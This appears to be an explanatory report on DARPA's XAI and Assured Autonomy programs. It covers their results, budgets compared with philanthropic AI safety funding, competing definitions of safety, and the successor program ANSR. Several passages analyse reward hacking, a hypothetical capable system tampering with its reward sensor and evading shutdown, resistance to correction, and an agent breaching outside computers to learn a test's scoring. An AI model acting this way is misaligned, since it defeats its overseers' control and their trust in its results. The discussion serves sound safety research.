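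Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle needed only basic guidance about its mission, whereas operators would previously have written detailed instructions. It did in one mission what would typically have taken several. This partly demonstrated better autonomy rather than better assurance, since a vehicle can finish an inspection faster without stronger evidence that it is safe.

DARPA gives almost no numbers in its account. It calls the undersea vehicle's savings in time and energy, and the improvement in HRL's system over a baseline, "significant", but doesn't say how large they were. It also doesn't say how many times each vehicle ran, how often the monitors missed a problem, or how often they raised a false alarm. It reports that the Boeing aircraft avoided an obstacle, but not how reliably it would do so.

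### The later phases and the targets

Results from Phases 2 and 3 are much harder to find. DARPA planned for Phase 2 to cover more hazards, make the systems more robust to changes in the environment, and improve their responses to problems. Cofer's slides from September 2020 describe a harder test for that phase, in which an aircraft with a learned component would have to stay a safe distance from other air traffic, with a conventional avoidance system as the fallback. The slides also list the problems of deciding whether to land or go around and whether to take off or abort, but they give no results for any of the three.

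A May 2022 Department of Defense notice lists William Martin as the program's lead and describes the program's goals but not its achievements. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox, publications, workshops and a competition for verification tools, but gives no measurements. Neither summary shows whether the program met the targets in Neema's slides, though performers may have reported later flight tests in their own papers.

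The targets for monitoring overhead were 50%, 30% and 10% in successive phases. The Vanderbilt papers give some figures for comparison, all from desktop computers.

| Monitoring software | Resource | Increase over the learned component alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and Koutsoukos, deep SVDD | Running time | 56% |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, autoencoder | Running time | 480–1,900% |
| Hartsell and colleagues, all monitors | Running time | 800% |
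| Hartsell and colleagues, all monitors | Graphics memory | 83% |
| Hartsell and colleagues, all monitors | Main processor use | 5% |

Only the processor figure is below the final target, though the SVDD monitor came close to the Phase 1 target. Most of the overhead came from detecting unfamiliar pictures, while ReSonAte's risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds. Hartsell and colleagues' monitors lengthened each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 miles per hour to travel almost 3 meters. In the emergency-braking test, the slowest autoencoder took 75 milliseconds per picture, but a new picture arrived every 50 milliseconds.

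These comparisons are probably too harsh. Neema's targets were relative to the whole system's normal use, while the table compares monitors with a single component. Engineers could also have made the monitors faster by the end of the program.

The target for physical trials is even harder to assess, because DARPA's Phase 1 account doesn't give the number of trials needed before or after using the tools. The final goal was 10 to 100 trials. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 10 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%, and 100 show that it is below about 3%. With 10,000 trials, the limit would be 0.03%. The simulated tests at Vanderbilt don't show that other evidence can make up for so few physical trials, since none of them compared the simulator's failure rates with those of a physical vehicle.

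## How did the money compare with philanthropic grants of the same years?

In its annual budget requests to Congress, DARPA budgeted about $33 million for XAI and Assured Autonomy together for fiscal year 2018. By one contemporary estimate, organizations working on the dangers of advanced AI spent about $22 million from 2014 to 2017. However, that estimate leaves out most research on explaining and verifying ordinary machine learning, which is the work DARPA funded.

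### DARPA's budget for the two programs

Each year's budget book gives figures for the previous fiscal year, the current one, and the one for which DARPA is requesting money. Fiscal year 2018, for example, ran from October 2017 to September 2018. The 2017 figures below come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), and the rest from the next year's edition, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019).

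| Fiscal year | XAI | Assured Autonomy | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.09 million | None | $11.09 million |
| 2018 | $17.45 million | $15.70 million | $33.15 million |
| 2019 | $18.83 million | $17.52 million | $36.35 million |
| 2020 (request) | $26.05 million | $25.55 million | $51.60 million |
| Total | $73.42 million | $58.77 million | $132.19 million |

These figures are budgets, not records of payments. XAI's teams started work in May 2017, less than five months before the fiscal year ended, so they probably did much of the work covered by that year's $11.09 million after it ended. The 2020 figure is a request, which Congress could change. Both programs were due to continue after September 2020, so their full cost was probably higher than the totals in the table.

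Budgets could shrink after DARPA had announced them. In February 2018, DARPA requested $22 million for XAI for the following fiscal year. A year later, it gave the figure as $18.83 million, about 14% less. The later budget book also moved the 2018 figures for both programs by exactly $1 million, down for XAI and up for Assured Autonomy. DARPA may have moved the money from one program to the other, though it doesn't explain the change.

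XAI and Assured Autonomy were medium-sized programs by DARPA's standards. In 2018, DARPA budgeted slightly less for the two combined than the $35.39 million it budgeted for RADICS, a program on restoring the power grid after a cyberattack. Its cybersecurity programs in the same part of the budget came to $262 million. XAI and Assured Autonomy made up almost half of the budget for DARPA's project on AI and human-machine cooperation in 2018, but less than a third of the project's 2020 request, because DARPA was starting several new AI programs.

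DARPA requested more money for both programs in 2020 to pay for further development and testing. It wanted to try XAI's methods on more problems and apply Assured Autonomy's tools to several vehicles.

### How much did each team get?

In 2016, Gunning told bidders to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year for each XAI development team. At that rate, four years of work by the 11 teams DARPA chose would cost between $35 million and $88 million. The $73 million that DARPA budgeted or requested for 2017 to 2020 falls within that planning range.

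As a rough check on the yearly figure, dividing XAI's entire 2018 budget equally among the 11 development teams would give each about $1.6 million. The true average was probably lower, since DARPA also had to pay the psychology team. Many development teams also had to split their share among several organizations. PARC had four partners, so even $2 million a year would have averaged $400,000 for each of the five organizations.

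SRI lists its Assured Autonomy funding as $2.02 million but gives no dates. If that covered the program's four planned years, SRI received about $500,000 a year. SRI was one of at least eight performers, and some of the others had to supply or operate vehicles, so its funding is a poor guide to the size of a typical contract.

### What the AI safety community spent

No budget book covers the philanthropic spending. In February 2017, Seb Farquhar published an estimate in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. It covered spending by organizations explicitly trying to reduce the risk that machines far more intelligent than people will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. His figure for 2017 is therefore a forecast, which he called "a very loose guess".

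| Year | AI safety spending, as estimated by Farquhar | DARPA's budget for XAI and Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Before the programs |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Before the programs |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Before the first contracts |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | $11.09 million |
| 2018 | No estimate | $33.15 million |

Two organizations did almost all of this work in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute, at the University of Oxford, mostly studied long-term strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, did technical research. Most of the growth in 2015 came from MIRI and the first researchers at technology companies.

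The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded a round of research grants in 2015. Grant money takes months to get through university administrations, so for the yearly totals Farquhar assumed that researchers spent none of these grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He based these shares on combined data, so they may be wrong for any single grant.

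According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and its giving in the area grew considerably from about then. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the same year.

Farquhar's estimate includes the cost of safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, which was not philanthropic spending. He put this very roughly at $300,000 per researcher per year, including overhead and computing. DeepMind probably had three or four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, who at that rate would cost $0.9 million to $1.2 million a year. Most of them had only just arrived, so they added much less than that to the 2016 total.

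Not all of the money was for technical research. Farquhar also counted work on strategy, ethics and outreach, and training in rationality. He thought one organization offering this training might account for more than a tenth of all AI safety spending in 2017.

### Did DARPA spend more?

The 2017 totals are almost the same, at $11.09 million for XAI and a forecast $10.5 million for the AI safety organizations. The difference is too small to matter because the forecast is rough and XAI's teams could have used little of the program's 2017 budget by the end of that September.

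DARPA's budget then tripled when Assured Autonomy began. It is less clear whether philanthropic spending kept up. Farquhar's forecast could not include grants announced after February 2017, and he deliberately left out the Future of Life Institute's next round and a new center planned by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. One large commitment could change the comparison. Farquhar mentioned that the MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million center but had not yet specified its exact plans. If a center of that size spent all its money on AI safety over five years, it would add $5.4 million a year, about half of his 2017 forecast.

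DARPA was one of the larger funders of research on reliable machine learning at this time. Its 2018 budget for the two programs was five times Farquhar's estimate of all spending on AI safety in 2016, the last year for which his figure was not a forecast.

More seriously, the two totals measure different things. Farquhar left out people who worked on verification, control, auditing or transparency for reasons other than long-term AI safety. He explained that this research is spread across mainstream computer science, where its relevance is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to find. XAI was a transparency program, and Assured Autonomy was a verification and control program, so by his rules neither would count as AI safety spending.

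This exclusion prevents double counting between the two columns, but it also means that neither column gives the total spent on making machine learning safe. If verification tools will matter for much more advanced systems, Assured Autonomy's budget counts as AI safety funding, and Farquhar's figures greatly understate the subject's funding. Little of that budget counts if advanced systems will fail in ways these tools can't address.

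Money is also an imperfect measure of effort. Farquhar pointed out that if a researcher moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI, their cost in his estimate would rise about tenfold, though their work might be similar. Several researchers made such moves in 2016, so part of the growth in spending reflects higher salaries. DARPA's figures have a similar problem, because Assured Autonomy needed aircraft, an underwater vehicle, an off-road vehicle and people to run them, and money spent on vehicle tests pays for less research time than money spent on researchers.

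### Large teams and small projects

The difference was larger per project than in total. More than 50 organizations had AI safety programs in 2016, according to AI Impacts, and MIRI alone had a budget of $1.75 million. The others therefore spent less than $100,000 each on average. Even the smallest XAI team in Gunning's plan would have had eight times that amount.

With less than $100,000 a year, a university group might support a graduate student or part of a more senior researcher's time. An XAI team could pay a machine learning group and a group that studied users, and run a large user study like Oregon State's. A small grant would have been enough to develop an explanation method like RISE, which needs a standard image classifier and some computing time, but probably not to test whether the method helped anyone.

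MIRI was the exception among the organizations in the estimate, with a budget about the size of a large XAI team's. It had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, making it the largest technical research group in Farquhar's survey.

### Contracts and grants

A contract usually commits a researcher to specified work, while a grant usually supports a project the researcher proposed and leaves more room to change it. This is a difference of degree, since a foundation can attach conditions to a grant and an agency can write a flexible contract. DARPA's standard form for a later cooperative agreement, which is neither a contract nor a grant, holds the recipient to both a separate description of the research and the recipient's own proposal.

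DARPA's contracts required regular reports and software, and Assured Autonomy's teams also had to work with other teams' tools and vehicles. This made some kinds of research much easier. For example, Berkeley's researchers could test a network that Boeing had built for an aircraft, which few university groups could have arranged on their own. But a researcher who found a better problem halfway through could not simply drop the vehicle to pursue it.

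Other research would have had little chance of a DARPA contract under either program. In 2014, MIRI had a focused technical agenda that placed little emphasis on deep learning. A theorist studying how a hypothetical, much more capable machine should make decisions would have had no system to show an analyst or install in a car. Donors who thought the question important could still fund several years of work on it.

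New research centers gave their staff a different kind of freedom. Farquhar noted that overall spending would grow slowly if the centers starting in 2017 were slow to hire. This suggests that the money was mainly for employing researchers, whose exact projects the funder did not need to know in advance. He also expected that people trained on the Future of Life Institute's projects might later join the larger centers. A grant could therefore help develop new researchers even if the original project produced little.

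DARPA set milestones, but it was still willing to fund projects that might fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) describes the agency's culture as one of risk-taking and tolerance for failure. The two budget books also suggest that DARPA's plans were fairly flexible.

| Work | Plan in February 2018 | Plan in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| XAI test problems | Define a "common" set in 2019 | Define a set in 2019, without the word "common"; use government-selected problems in 2020 |
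| XAI software for predicting how well explanations work | Deliver it in 2019 | Refine it in 2019 and again in 2020 |
| Assured Autonomy challenge problems | Produce them in 2018 | Produce them in 2019 |
| Assured Autonomy tests on several vehicles | Apply the tools in 2019 | Apply the tools in 2020 |

Some of these changes may be delays, and others may reflect work that continued for more than a year. DARPA may also have produced an initial set of challenge problems on time and then added more. But the row on predictive software suggests that milestones were not always met. DARPA still promised Congress this software in March 2019, and there is little sign that the psychology team ever delivered it.

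An outside evaluator is also, in principle, a major advantage of a contract, because it can show that a method doesn't work before its inventors are ready to admit it. A grant recipient might spend years on a mistaken idea before anyone checked. But XAI's teams ran their own Phase 1 experiments, and the published studies lack the planned comparison. The contracts let DARPA ask for evidence that a grantmaker might never see, but the program didn't always make that evidence public.

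Neither kind of funding was permanent. Farquhar warned that there might be a "funding cliff" in 2018, when academic grants to the Future of Life Institute's recipients and the Future of Humanity Institute were due to end. DARPA's funding for its performers also had fixed end dates, and their budgets could change every year. A researcher who wanted to study a question for ten years would have needed a series of funders either way.

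### Who received both kinds of money?

Berkeley is the clearest case of a university with both kinds of funding. It led an XAI team and worked on Assured Autonomy, and Farquhar listed its Center for Human-Compatible AI among the centers starting up with grants in 2017. The overlap is between institutions rather than researchers. Trevor Darrell led Berkeley's XAI team, while other researchers built VerifAI for Assured Autonomy. A large university can receive money for two subjects without the groups working together.

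MIT is a weaker case. It was part of Raytheon BBN's XAI team, and the planned $27 million center was to be at its Media Lab, but it was not yet clear how much of the center's work would concern AI safety.

Oregon State led one XAI team, was a partner in another and worked with Galois on Assured Autonomy. Stanford does not appear among XAI's teams or the known performers on Assured Autonomy. Farquhar's estimate doesn't show whether researchers at either university also received money from the Future of Life Institute, because AI Impacts groups the institute's grants by field and doesn't list the recipients.

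Paper acknowledgements are better evidence because they connect particular research to its funders. For example, Oregon State's 2018 paper on reducing game players to diagrams credits a DARPA contract. An acknowledgement that named both DARPA and a philanthropic funder would show that both had supported the work, but not how much of it each had paid for. *Guided Zoom* credits both XAI and IARPA, but this doesn't show whether either agency's money alone would have been enough.

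Money can also pass through several funders before it reaches a researcher. Farquhar cites a strategy research center run by the Future of Humanity Institute. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the center through the Future of Life Institute. A list of its direct funders would miss the two original donors, and adding up what every organization gave would count the same money more than once. DARPA's payments to lead contractors and their partners create the same difficulty.

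### Did one funder's money lead to the other's?

No public record discussed here shows that a philanthropic grant led to a DARPA contract, or that a DARPA contract led to a grant. The dates also make some connections unlikely.

DARPA published its call for XAI in August 2016. If the Future of Life Institute's recipients spent 37% of their grant money evenly over that year, they had used less than a quarter of the total by August. Few of their projects could have produced results in time to influence the call. Gunning may still have known about the grants or talked to applicants, but any connection would then have been through ideas rather than results.

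DARPA's contracts can't explain the early growth in AI safety spending either. By Farquhar's estimate, that spending almost quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, and XAI's teams did not start work until May 2017. The programs could have influenced philanthropists after that, for example by training researchers or making explanation a more respectable subject. Showing this would require more specific evidence, such as a grant application that built on a DARPA project or a funder's statement that XAI had influenced its decision.

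The only documented link is between the two DARPA programs. In its 2018 budget book, DARPA called Assured Autonomy "an outgrowth" of XAI, and it left the phrase out the next year. But Assured Autonomy can't have grown out of XAI's test results, because DARPA announced it in August 2017, about three months after XAI's teams started work and more than a year before XAI's first formal tests.

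## Did DARPA and the philanthropic funders mean the same thing by safety?

DARPA and the philanthropic funders meant partly the same thing by safety. Both wanted learned systems to behave well in conditions that nobody had tested. The researchers whom the philanthropists supported or cited also worried that a system might do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm, because they had specified the wrong thing. DARPA wrote very little about that problem in its plans for XAI and Assured Autonomy.

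### What DARPA meant by safety

In his slides, Neema defined assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". Before engineers can declare a vehicle safe, they have to write down what it must and must not do. Assured Autonomy's tools would then provide evidence that the vehicle meets these "explicitly stated functional and safety goals", as DARPA put it in the program's announcement. For Boeing's taxiing aircraft, the main goal was to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

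DARPA also discussed a standard called "equivalent levels of safety", under which an autonomous vehicle must be at least as safe as the human-operated vehicle it replaces. Suppose soldiers who drive supply trucks have two accidents per million miles. An autonomous truck would pass if it had two or fewer over the same distance. DARPA considered this standard impractical on its own because it would take too much testing.

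The comparison has one advantage over Neema's approach because it counts every accident, whatever the cause. If engineers instead show that a truck meets a list of goals, somebody has to think of each hazard and put it on the list.

DARPA also wanted operators to be able to tell whether a deployed system was still working reliably, so they could act if it wasn't. XAI was mostly about this side of safety. Gunning wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

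Together, the two programs imply that a system is safe if it meets its stated requirements and its operator knows when to rely on it, though DARPA never combined these ideas into one definition.

### What the philanthropists meant by safety

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave examples of the research it had in mind. Tegmark was the institute's president, and the article had first appeared in a magazine the year before. It divides the work of making AI robust into four questions:

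- Verification: did the engineers build the system right?
- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can they keep outsiders from manipulating it?
- Control: if they built it wrong, can people still correct it while it is running?

The difference between verification and validity matters most here. A proof about a system has the form

φ ⇒ ψ,

where φ describes the environment and ψ is the requirement. If φ is true, the system's behavior satisfies ψ. In Vanderbilt's cruise-control proof, φ included the absence of friction, and ψ was the minimum gap between the cars.

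Russell and colleagues point out that a system with a correct proof can still do harm in two ways. φ may be false, as it would be for a car on a real road. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement, so that a system satisfying it still does something undesirable. Assured Autonomy's monitors can check parts of φ while a vehicle is running. Nobody can check ψ this way, because that would take a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to compare it with. Software engineers often find correct specifications harder to write than correct code.

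Neema's slides deal mainly with φ. He wrote that for well-designed conventional systems, the validity of assurance is "limited only by the accuracy of models and test coverage". That is true only if the requirements are right. The Pentagon knew they could be wrong, since it distinguishes verification from validation. But in Neema's plan, engineers start from the requirements, and none of the four technical areas was about checking whether they were correct. At best, his simulations for provoking unanticipated behavior might reveal a missing requirement.

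Two months before Gunning's call, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents by their causes. The paper defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example was a robot that cleans an office.

| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
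| The designer chose the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no messes |
| The objective is right but too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost cellphone because it can rarely ask people what is theirs |
| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
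| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Distribution shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

Four of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, so it was not a funder's statement. But Open Philanthropy recommended it to readers who wanted to know more about the technical problems, in a May 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky explaining why the organization was making AI risk a priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky separated misuse of AI from accidents. He expected accidents to happen when the goals programmers formally specify differ from the ones they intend, and when systems fail to notice a major change in their surroundings.

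Karnofsky was thinking about much larger accidents than a vehicle crash. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. By this he meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought an accident with such a system could be a global catastrophe, though this was not very likely overall and the AI systems of 2016 did not pose these risks. Russell and colleagues made a similar argument for early research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down.

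Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing such extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. They preferred to study practical problems with existing techniques. So AI safety researchers disagreed about which accidents to discuss, though they agreed that a wrong objective was a major cause. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, used the term "misalignment risks" for the question of whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. By then he had moved to Open Philanthropy and led its work on AI.

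### Where the two agendas overlap

| Problem | DARPA's two programs | AI safety agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Assured Autonomy: proofs of safety and liveness | A priority for Russell and colleagues; relevant work for Karnofsky |
| Safe exploration | Assured Autonomy: learning that respects safety limits | One of the five problems in Amodei and colleagues |
| Distribution shift | Assured Autonomy: runtime monitors. XAI: analysts who notice that a model has become unreliable | One of the five problems |
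| Explanation | The purpose of XAI | Relevant work for Karnofsky; a neighboring subject for Amodei and colleagues |
| Security | Assured Autonomy: safety "in adversarial environments" | One of the four questions in Russell and colleagues |
| Human control | Operators who can tell when to rely on a system and when to step in | One of the four questions |
| Side effects | Covered only where engineers write a requirement against them | One of the five problems |
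| Reward hacking | Not mentioned | One of the five problems |
| Scalable oversight | Not mentioned | One of the five problems |
| Loss of control of a system that resists correction | Not mentioned | A long-term priority for Russell and colleagues |

"Not mentioned" means absent from Gunning's technical description of XAI in his call, and from the slides, announcement and web page for Assured Autonomy. DARPA published many other documents, so people at the agency may have thought about these problems.

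The overlap is especially close on distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well on unfamiliar inputs and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. They knew of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for falling back on a cautious policy, but of no work that combined the two. Collins did something close to this for Assured Autonomy, with software that included a monitor for unfamiliar camera images and could slow or stop the aircraft.

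There was a similar gap in verification. Amodei and colleagues praised researchers who had formally verified the US collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but noted that this community had not worked much on modern machine learning, where such proofs were often infeasible. A year later, DARPA announced a program to extend those methods to learned components. Russell and colleagues had cited two earlier DARPA programs, HACMS and SAFE, as good examples of work on provably correct and secure software.

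Both sides worried about trust. DARPA feared that the military would not adopt systems it couldn't trust, and Amodei and colleagues warned that small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems.

Loss of control, however, was not a realistic danger for the systems DARPA was testing. As Russell and colleagues describe it, a system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task afterwards. It may also have a reason to acquire more resources or information than its designers expected. A "corrigible" system doesn't try to avoid being switched off, repurposed or altered. Assured Autonomy's Simplex architecture depends on a trusted controller being able to take over from the learned component. Boeing's network only estimated the aircraft's position and heading, so it could not plan to prevent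 this takeover. For a system that can make plans and affect the computer it runs on, engineers would need a separate argument that the trusted controller could take over.

### When a proof makes a system safe

Suppose engineers prove that, under certain conditions, a taxiing aircraft will stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline and so won't leave the runway sideways. The proof doesn't cover a truck parked on the centerline, so the engineers need another requirement for obstacles. They may need several more, but pilots and regulators can read them and point out what is missing. If the requirements are right, an aircraft that meets them is safe.

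A proof can also guarantee bad behavior. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, but which can also empty its container onto the floor. Suppose the floor has 10 grams of dirt, and the robot takes one minute to vacuum it all up and one minute to dump it out again.

| What the robot does for ten minutes | Dirt collected | Minutes that end with a clean floor |
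|---|---|---|
| Vacuums once, then waits | 10 grams | 10 |
| Vacuums and dumps in turn | 50 grams | 5 |

If the reward is the amount of dirt collected, the second robot earns five times as much as the first. Engineers who proved that the second robot maximizes its reward would also prove that it keeps dumping dirt on the floor. The proof would be correct, but neither it nor tests against the same requirement would reveal the mistake in the reward.

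Rewarding a clean floor instead would give the first robot 10 points and the second 5, but the robot would still have to measure cleanliness. If the reward depends on its own camera, a robot that covers the lens might get 10 points for doing nothing. Karnofsky describes how a much more capable system could similarly change its reward sensor to always report the maximum, then avoid anyone who could repair the sensor or shut the system down. It might do this only after it had become sophisticated and had enough real-world data to discover the possibility, so it could appear safe in every earlier test.

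The requirements for a runway can have gaps too, but Boeing's hand-written controller doesn't search for them. Reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior earns more reward, so if a loophole earns a high reward, training may well find it. Assured Autonomy included policies trained this way, such as the braking controller in Vanderbilt's simulated car. If that controller's only goal were to avoid collisions, it could succeed by never letting the car move. Neema's demand for proofs of liveness would rule out that loophole.

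Some of DARPA's other methods would also help, although engineers developed them to catch errors rather than loopholes. Collins used GPS to check the aircraft's position without relying on the neural network. Similarly, a separate camera on the ceiling could check whether the floor is clean, even if the robot covered its own lens.

### Can designers write a better objective?

Designers could add a penalty for each kind of damage they can think of. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because an office contains too many things that a robot could break or disturb. They discussed a general penalty for changing the environment instead. If s₀ is the state of the office at the start and s is its state now, the robot would maximize something like

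reward − k · d(s, s₀),

where d measures how different the two states are and k sets the size of the penalty. Unfortunately, this also penalizes changes that the robot did not cause. If a worker moved a chair, the robot would have a reason to move it back.

A better version compares the state of the office with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how designers measure differences, since a spinning fan counts as constant change under one measure and no change under another.

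Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing a robot's "empowerment", a measure of how much its actions can determine what happens next. This could discourage the robot from taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But empowerment measures how precisely the robot can control things, not how much they matter. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses gives the robot only one bit of empowerment, because it can either press the button or not. The robot has far more empowerment if someone writes down everything it does, even if nobody reads the notes.

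A system could also learn its goals from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers what someone wants by watching how they behave. Russell and colleagues thought a powerful system that acts in many areas of life might need something like this, because nobody could write down all the relevant preferences. Even turning the law into a formula was far beyond anyone's ability, and it would not be enough, since laws depend on people to interpret them sensibly.

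These were research proposals, not solutions. DARPA avoided much of the difficulty by choosing tasks for which experts could write requirements, such as following a runway or obeying the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. That was a reasonable way to make progress on proofs and monitors, but success on those tasks does little to show how to specify goals for a system with a much wider range of actions.

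### Is reliability research AI safety?

There are reasons to think that DARPA and the philanthropic funders meant the same thing by safety. Assured Autonomy funded work on safe exploration and distribution shift, two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues. Karnofsky's list of relevant technical challenges includes transparency, robustness and the formal verification of deep learning. More recently, *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities, put formal verification and control theory in the same category of AI safety research as decision theory, one of MIRI's research subjects.

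Another view is that reliability research doesn't address the central problem. Amodei and colleagues also provide the best support for this view, writing that a wrong objective can lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Better reliability could even make things worse. A vacuum cleaner with a well-tested motor and a monitor for its sensors would dump dirt and collect it again more efficiently than one that kept breaking down. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the more moderate position that some of the methods for making ordinary software safe apply to AI, but developers can't rely on them alone.

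None of these writers argues that reliability research is useless, and Russell and colleagues explicitly asked for more of it. They disagree mostly about how much of the problem would remain if it succeeded. The two claims are compatible because a safe system needs both a correct objective and the ability to pursue it reliably in unfamiliar conditions.

Defenders of DARPA's approach can also reply that people need explanations and monitors to oversee a system, whatever its goal. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an interview from XAI's first phase, Gunning described a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Its answers were mostly right, but an explanation method showed that it relied on snow, which appeared in all the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. The classifier had learned the wrong rule even though its designers had the right goal.

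An explanation could expose a wrong goal too. If the vacuum cleaner displayed the reward it expected from each action, as Oregon State's game-playing agent did, its owner would see why it was about to empty its container. Explanations could also help with scalable oversight by making each check quicker. If a supervisor needs six minutes to judge a decision without an explanation and two minutes with one, they can check 30 decisions an hour instead of 10.

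This reply has limits. XAI's own user studies found that reading explanations takes effort and often doesn't improve decisions. Karnofsky warned that people may struggle to tell harmful behavior from merely clever behavior. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a monitor that is itself a trained model can fail silently on unfamiliar data.

Real accidents may not fit neatly into either side's categories. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with real cases and looks for aspects that existing frameworks don't adequately address. Suppose an AI agent taking a cybersecurity test breaks into an outside company's computers to find out how the test is scored. An engineer from Assured Autonomy might see a failure of containment and monitoring, while Amodei and colleagues might see something close to reward hacking. Both descriptions fit, so one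 system can have both problems, but the distinction still helps identify what needs fixing.

### Does reliability research speed up autonomous weapons?

DARPA wanted the military to use more autonomous systems. On the Assured Autonomy web page, Neema listed the lack of strong assurance among the obstacles to adopting them. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the program would promote trust in machine autonomy and speed its adoption. When XAI began, Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) listed autonomous war-fighting and surveillance in the air and under the sea as possible uses.

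Critics of autonomous weapons can therefore object that research of this kind removes a reason not to use them. Russell and colleagues did not discuss XAI or Assured Autonomy, but they asked whether such weapons would cause accidental battles or make governments less reluctant to go to war, and cited the philosopher Peter Asaro. They also noted that some organizations wanted a ban. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that an open letter about the dangers of AI, including autonomous weapons, had more than 20,000 signatures.

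Safer machines can lead to more accidents if people use them more. Suppose a military runs 1,000 missions a year with an autonomous vehicle, and 2% of them end in a serious accident. New tools cut the rate to 1%, and commanders respond by running 3,000 missions a year. Serious accidents rise from 20 to 30 a year.

One reply is that armed forces may use autonomous systems whether or not anyone has shown that they are safe. The Pentagon reported in 2015 that some autonomy technology had skipped formal testing. If that happens again, better tools could prevent accidents without making the use of these systems much more common. An accurate assurance case can also give commanders a reason to keep a system out of service. And DARPA planned to release the tools publicly, so makers of civilian cars and aircraft could use them too.

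Supporters can also argue that explanations help keep people responsible for what a weapon does. Russell and colleagues asked how a military could keep responsibility with specific people, and a record of a machine's reasons would make that easier. But the two DARPA programs are in tension here. XAI gave the operator more information, while Neema complained that current systems needed substantial operator involvement, which "severely limits operational gains". If a vehicle needs less supervision, there are fewer decisions for which a particular person is clearly responsible.

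Accident rates also leave out intended harm. A weapon that reliably hits the target its commander chose could meet DARPA's definition of safety even if the attack was illegal. Engineers could include legal limits in the requirements, and some would be fairly easy to check, such as a rule against leaving a marked area of the map. A rule against attacking civilians would be much harder to check because the weapon would have to recognize them, which raises the same problem as specifying a pedestrian.

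## Which later research and government programs built on this work?

Assured Autonomy has one clear successor at DARPA, a 2022 program called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Sandeep Neema conceived both programs, and DARPA justified ANSR by citing problems that Assured Autonomy had left unsolved. XAI's strongest link to later DARPA work is Patrick Shafto, who led XAI's Rutgers team and went on to manage a DARPA program on predicting how well AI models will perform. The evidence for other links is weaker. Many of the ideas in XAI and Assured Autonomy were older than either program, so a later project with similar ideas may have got them elsewhere.

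### What ANSR changed

Neema worked at DARPA from July 2016 to September 2022, according to DARPA's speaker biography *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), appeared three months before he left. According to the call, Assured Autonomy had produced verification tools, monitors and recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases, but high levels of autonomy were still out of reach.

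One reason was that engineers could now find a network's defects faster but could repair them only by retraining, which might not work. The Berkeley group had this problem when it retrained TaxiNet with extra images of the runway crossing. Another was that a vehicle that often switches to its fallback controller stays safe but may not finish its mission. If a drone has a 2% chance of triggering its fallback each minute, it has about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of flying for an hour without doing so.

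DARPA wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, the older kind of AI that uses explicit rules, equations and logic. Engineers can check rules against a specification, but rules cope badly with camera images and with situations nobody anticipated. The call sketches one way to train a hybrid system:

1. Train a neural network on the data.
2. Search for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the data.
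3. Combine the result with the network and measure the fit again.
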